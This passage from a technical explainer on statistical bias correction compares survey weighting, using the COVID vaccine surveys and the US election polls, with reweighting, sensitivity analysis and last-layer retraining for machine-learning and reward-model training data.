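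*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), a larger study, applied four techniques to ten models, targeting one of race, religion, gender or profession each time. The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 cases, while 31.5% of the scores for the other three categories got significantly worse. The score combines stereotyping with the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones, so some of the declines may be general damage to the model. Most of the corrections failed on their own target, so the study is weak evidence about the side effects of a correction that works.

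### Surveys with a known answer

Survey statisticians sometimes learn the true answer after they publish an estimate, but developers of reward models almost never do. The weights and the bias formula are the same in surveys as in training, but the consequences of omitting a factor can differ, because a survey estimates one average and training selects a whole function. The omission can make a network rely on a different cue, as in UrbanCars, which has no equivalent in a weighted average. It can also be harmless if the network is flexible and the input reveals the factor. Surveys can therefore show how much bias remains after careful weighting, but not how much accuracy a model would lose.

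Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of US adults with official counts of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine (*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*). All three surveys overestimated uptake in May 2021, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Survey | Responses | Error | Weighting variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | Age, gender, state and some attributes of Facebook users |
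| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per round | 14 points | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4.2 points | Age, gender, race, education, region, urban or rural area, income and, in some rounds, party |

If the official counts were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error could have been from 14 to 20 points. The survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the researchers' graph. The Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

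To explain how so large a survey could be so wrong, Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of respondents, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responding and the answer. With 250,000 respondents from about 255 million adults, the square root is 32. For a share near one half, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points.

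By April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size, after allowing for bias, was below 10, so its error was about what you would expect from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. Kish's formula, which ignores bias, would have given an effective sample size of about 170,000.

The Facebook survey did not weight on education. After weighting, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. This omission explains only a small part of the error. If the Household Pulse survey's vaccination rates by education are roughly right, the skew in education added about 3 points to the Facebook survey's total error of 11 points in late March. The Household Pulse survey weighted on both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May.

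When the researchers also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, its error grew by 1 point, to 2 points. How the surveys recruited respondents apparently mattered more than the choice of weights. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to people who had none. The Facebook survey invited active users of the site, and the Census Bureau contacted households for which it had a phone number or email address. Small surveys were not always accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

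### The election polls of 2016 and 2020

US election pollsters added education to their weighting after many state polls left it out in 2016, but a large error still followed. People with more education are more likely to answer polls, and in 2016 they were also more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviewed the 2016 results and named the missing education weighting as one reason state polls had underestimated Donald Trump. Another was that many voters decided late.

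By the 2020 US presidential election, most pollsters weighted on education. AAPOR's review found that the final national polls still overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points on average, and state polls by 4.3. The national polls' average error was the largest in 40 years. AAPOR ruled out failure to weight on education and voters deciding late as the main cause. One possible remaining explanation was that the Trump supporters who answered polls differed from those who did not, even within the same party and level of education. AAPOR could not confirm this because the polls had no answers from people who declined to take part.

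## How can one check a correction and guard against missing factors?

Pollsters in 2020 learned how wrong they had been when officials counted the votes. Developers have no similar result to check their corrections against unless they arrange one, and the easiest checks detect only some kinds of error.

### Checks that need no outcomes

The simplest check uses only the weights. Estimated density ratios should average about 1 over the training data, and a low effective sample size means that a few examples dominate the result. But a high effective sample size does not show that the weights are right. In the example with experts and novices, the language weights leave an effective sample size of 360 out of 1,000, while the correct weights would leave only 180.

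A balance table compares the weighted training data with the target data, one recorded property at a time. Suppose that after weighting by language, 30% of the company's training prompts are requests for code, compared with 20% of the prompts from its pilot. Analysts usually divide the gap by the property's standard deviation, which here gives 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 is a problem, so the company should weight by topic as well as language.

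Balance tables miss skewed combinations of factors. In the earlier example, most English-language users were novices and most other users were experts, yet language and expertise would each look perfectly balanced in the table.

A classifier two-sample test can find such combinations. Developers train a classifier to tell weighted training inputs from target inputs, then measure its accuracy on held-out inputs, giving each of the two groups half the total weight. If the two distributions match, no classifier can beat 50% except by chance. In the example above, a classifier that uses both properties reaches 65%.

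The standard error of that accuracy is about $\tfrac14\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}} + 1/m}$ when the distributions match, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of held-out training inputs and $m$ is the number of target inputs. With 200 held-out training inputs, 200 target inputs and the company's language weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 72 and the standard error is 3.4 points.

Whether this test would reveal the shortage of experts depends on how clearly the prompts show expertise. If they showed it perfectly, the classifier would reach 70% accuracy. If the only sign were a word that appears in 60% of experts' prompts and 40% of novices', it would reach 54%, which the company could easily attribute to chance. If the prompts contained no sign of expertise, accuracy would stay at 50% however many the company collected. High accuracy can also come from an incidental difference, such as date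 format, so developers need to check what the classifier uses.

Neither check uses outcomes, so neither can show that target users would judge the same prompts differently. Hartman and Huang call the ignorability assumption strong and untestable, although analysts can test some of its implications.

### Labelled examples from the target

The company can test its corrected estimate directly by collecting outcomes from the target population. If its estimate of 55% were 10 points too high, about 400 verdicts from randomly chosen future users would give it an 80% chance of detecting the error, allowing for noise in both the estimate and the new sample. The users must be a random sample, because volunteers recruited through the old channel would again include too few experts. Sending target prompts to the company's usual annotators would not help either, because the verdicts would still reflect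 the annotators' preferences.

Small gaps in rare groups take far more data. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for most users and 85% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of the data. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a random sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2}\left[\frac{0.85\times0.15}{0.05}+\frac{0.90\times0.10}{0.95}\right] \approx 8{,}300$$

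examples, of which about 415 come from the rare group. Sampling the group deliberately is much cheaper.

| Five-point gap | Random sample | Half from the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 90% | 8,300 | 1,370 |
| 47.5% against 52.5% | 16,500 | 3,130 |

Deliberate sampling works only if someone knows which group to look for. Even well-known groups can be too small in standard test sets to measure accuracy precisely. The CelebA test images that Vitry and colleagues used include only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a margin of error of about 7 points.

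A model's errors on labelled held-out data can also suggest a factor that nobody recorded. Vitry and colleagues break the network's internal activations into a small set of concepts, then nudge the activations of each misclassified image towards the correct label. A concept is suspect if the nudge tends to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly predicted that class. On Waterbirds, the suspect concepts were mostly backgrounds. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts left it at 43.7%. The method works only if there are enough errors to analyse.

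### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

Developers without labelled target data can still work out how strong an omitted factor would have to be to change their conclusion. Hartman and Huang do this by trying different values for the two unknowns in the bias formula given earlier, $R^2$ (how far the factor would change the weights) and $\rho$ (how closely the errors in the weights follow the outcome).

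Researchers tested the approach on an ABC News/Washington Post poll of 770 Michigan voters from October 2020. They weighted the poll by age, gender, race, education, party and whether respondents were born-again Christians, to match a large academic survey of people who had voted. The poll's Democratic margin was 7.25 points before weighting and 4.57 after. Joe Biden won the state by 2.78 points, so weighting removed 60% of the error.

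The conclusion at stake was that Biden would win, so the question is what could reduce the margin to a threshold $b^*$ of zero. Hartman and Huang summarise the answer in a robustness value,

$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{a^2+4a}-a\right), \qquad a = \frac{(\hat\mu - b^*)^2}{\mathrm{var}(Y)\,\mathrm{var}(w)},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the weighted estimate. An omitted factor would erase the lead if $R^2$ and $\rho^2$ both equalled $RV$. For Michigan this value is 0.11, which means a correlation of 0.33.

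They judge whether such a factor is plausible by comparing it with known factors. They leave one variable out, recompute the weights, and treat the change as the error that an equally strong unknown factor would cause. If the variance of that change is $r$ times the variance of the full weights, the implied $R^2$ is $r/(1+r)$. The last column of the table shows how many times the bias would have to grow to erase Biden's lead.

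| Variable left out | $R^2$ | $\rho$ | Implied bias (points) | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.18 | −0.11 | −1.87 | 2.4 |
| Race | 0.13 | 0.04 | +0.58 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.56 | 8.1 |
| Education | 0.34 | 0.02 | +0.52 | 8.8 |
| Born-again Christian | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.46 | 10.0 |
| Age | 0.26 | 0.01 | +0.12 | 37.6 |

Leaving out party or gender understates the Democratic margin, so a similar missing factor would also have to work in the opposite direction to overturn the Michigan result. Hartman and Huang conclude that this result is quite robust. In North Carolina, where the weighted poll showed Biden behind by 0.37 points, a missing factor 31% as strong as party would have changed the predicted winner.

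The Michigan prediction was right, but the margin was still 1.79 points too high. That error is about the size of the party benchmark and three times the size of any other. The poll may have missed a factor nearly as influential as party, although with a standard error of 2.56 points, chance could also explain the gap.

Hartman and Huang set no cut-off for these measures, because a large multiple can also mean that none of the known variables matters much. The company can compare a missing factor only with language. Leaving language out moves the estimate by 12 points, from 55% to 67%, so a factor 42% as strong as language could lower the estimate from 55% to 50%. Expertise is 83% as strong as language, so the company has little basis for claiming that most of its future users prefer longer answers.

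### Letting every weight be wrong by a set factor

Another kind of analysis, the marginal sensitivity model, makes no assumption about $\rho$. It supposes that each correct weight lies within a factor $\Lambda$ of the one in use,

$$\frac{w_i}{\Lambda} \le w_i^* \le \Lambda\, w_i,$$

and finds the highest and lowest estimates that any such weights could give. The original version limits the odds of selection instead, which comes to nearly the same thing when the sample is a small part of the population. To allow for sampling noise as well, analysts can recompute the bounds on many resampled versions of the data.

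The company knows that each language group should have half the total weight. Within each group, the highest estimate comes from giving verdicts for the longer answer as much weight as allowed, and the lowest comes from giving them as little as allowed.

| Λ | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 51.7% | 58.4% |
| 1.5 | 40.8% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 85.0% |

The majority for longer answers is guaranteed only up to a $\Lambda$ of about 1.15. The correct weights for experts are three times the language weights, so the company would need $\Lambda = 3$ to be sure that the range includes the true value. That range is too wide to be useful, because the worst case assumes that the errors in the weights are as strongly correlated with the verdicts as the limits allow. Huang also objects that $\Lambda$ has no natural upper limit, so analysts must justify their choice using knowledge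 of the subject.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

If a check reveals a problem and the developers can label the groups involved, deep feature reweighting (DFR) is often the repair that takes the least compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the method, which retrains a network's last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. This reweights the network's features, not its training examples.

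DFR works because a network that relies on a spurious cue has often learned the right features too. A standard Waterbirds classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when plain grey replaced the image backgrounds. The table compares DFR with Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

| Data set | Standard, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Change in average accuracy with DFR (points) |
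|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | −3.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | −4.0 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | −0.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | −4.9 |

Refitting only the last layer takes little computation. With the features of 1.2 million images already stored, it took minutes on one graphics processor. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also changes only the last layer when learning weights for individual examples, because this greatly reduces the computation.

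The main requirement for last-layer retraining is balanced data, which also account for most of its benefit. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports that ordinary training on equally balanced data gave similar worst-group accuracy, so the main advantage of retraining only the last layer is that it takes less compute.

DFR also needs enough rare examples. When Delzer and Bender had eight images per group, it raised worst-group accuracy on one set of synthetic squares only from 1.8% to 4.8%. When they had 93 microscope images of ovarian follicles per group, it raised that accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. They had to reuse training images for the balanced set, which probably weakened the method.

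Whitening the features first, so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, sometimes helps. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports that whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Without DFR or any group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. Whitening reduces reliance on the features that vary most, so it helps only if the spurious cue is among them.

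All these tests used classifiers. A reward model also usually ends in a linear layer, so developers could refit that layer on preference pairs balanced by user group, but the gains may not carry over. DFR balances only labelled groups, so, like subsampling in UrbanCars, it would leave an unlabelled cue in place.

### Recording more about each example

Developers can test whether a factor matters even if they record it only in the training data. In the Michigan poll, 67% of respondents were following the election very closely after weighting, but the share among all voters was unknown. Hartman and Huang recomputed the weights for every possible share from 0% to 100%. The estimate barely changed, so they could rule out this measure of political interest as a serious threat.

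The company would have learned the opposite about expertise. If it had asked each user one question about their experience, it could have calculated that the longer answer wins 60% of the time if none of the target users are experts and 35% if all of them are. It would then have known to find out how many of its target users were experts.

Such records are easy to make during data collection but often impossible to reconstruct later. For preference data, they include an annotator identifier that links repeated judgements, the annotator's relevant background, the date and source of the prompt, and the model that wrote each response. Personal details create privacy risks, so developers have a reason to collect only those that could plausibly affect the judgements.

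### Collecting more of the rare data

New data can add information about a rare group, which weights cannot do. If the company collected another 100 comparisons from users outside its English-language group, the standard error of its estimate would fall from 2.6 points to 1.9. With its usual mix of users, it would need about 840 new comparisons to reach the same precision. Targeted collection is therefore cheaper unless a comparison from the rare group costs more than eight times as much as an ordinary one.

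Generated examples are a possible substitute. Delzer and Bender tested a method that alters an image just enough to change the classifier's answer, then asks an expert whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of nine data set versions, and its worst-group accuracy on the squares was 88.3%. However, it needed the most computing, and a model trained on balanced data stood in for the expert, which gave the method information that the others lacked. On one set of tissue images, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

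Collecting more data from a rare group won't correct for an omitted factor if the recruitment stays the same. But a random sample of future users would have the right share of experts even if nobody recorded expertise. An estimate from 23 verdicts in such a sample would have the same typical error as one from the company's 1,000 weighted comparisons, much as small random samples could have matched the accuracy of the huge vaccine surveys. With a few hundred verdicts, the company could also measure the error left by its weights and subtract it, as the residual correction for AI judges does.
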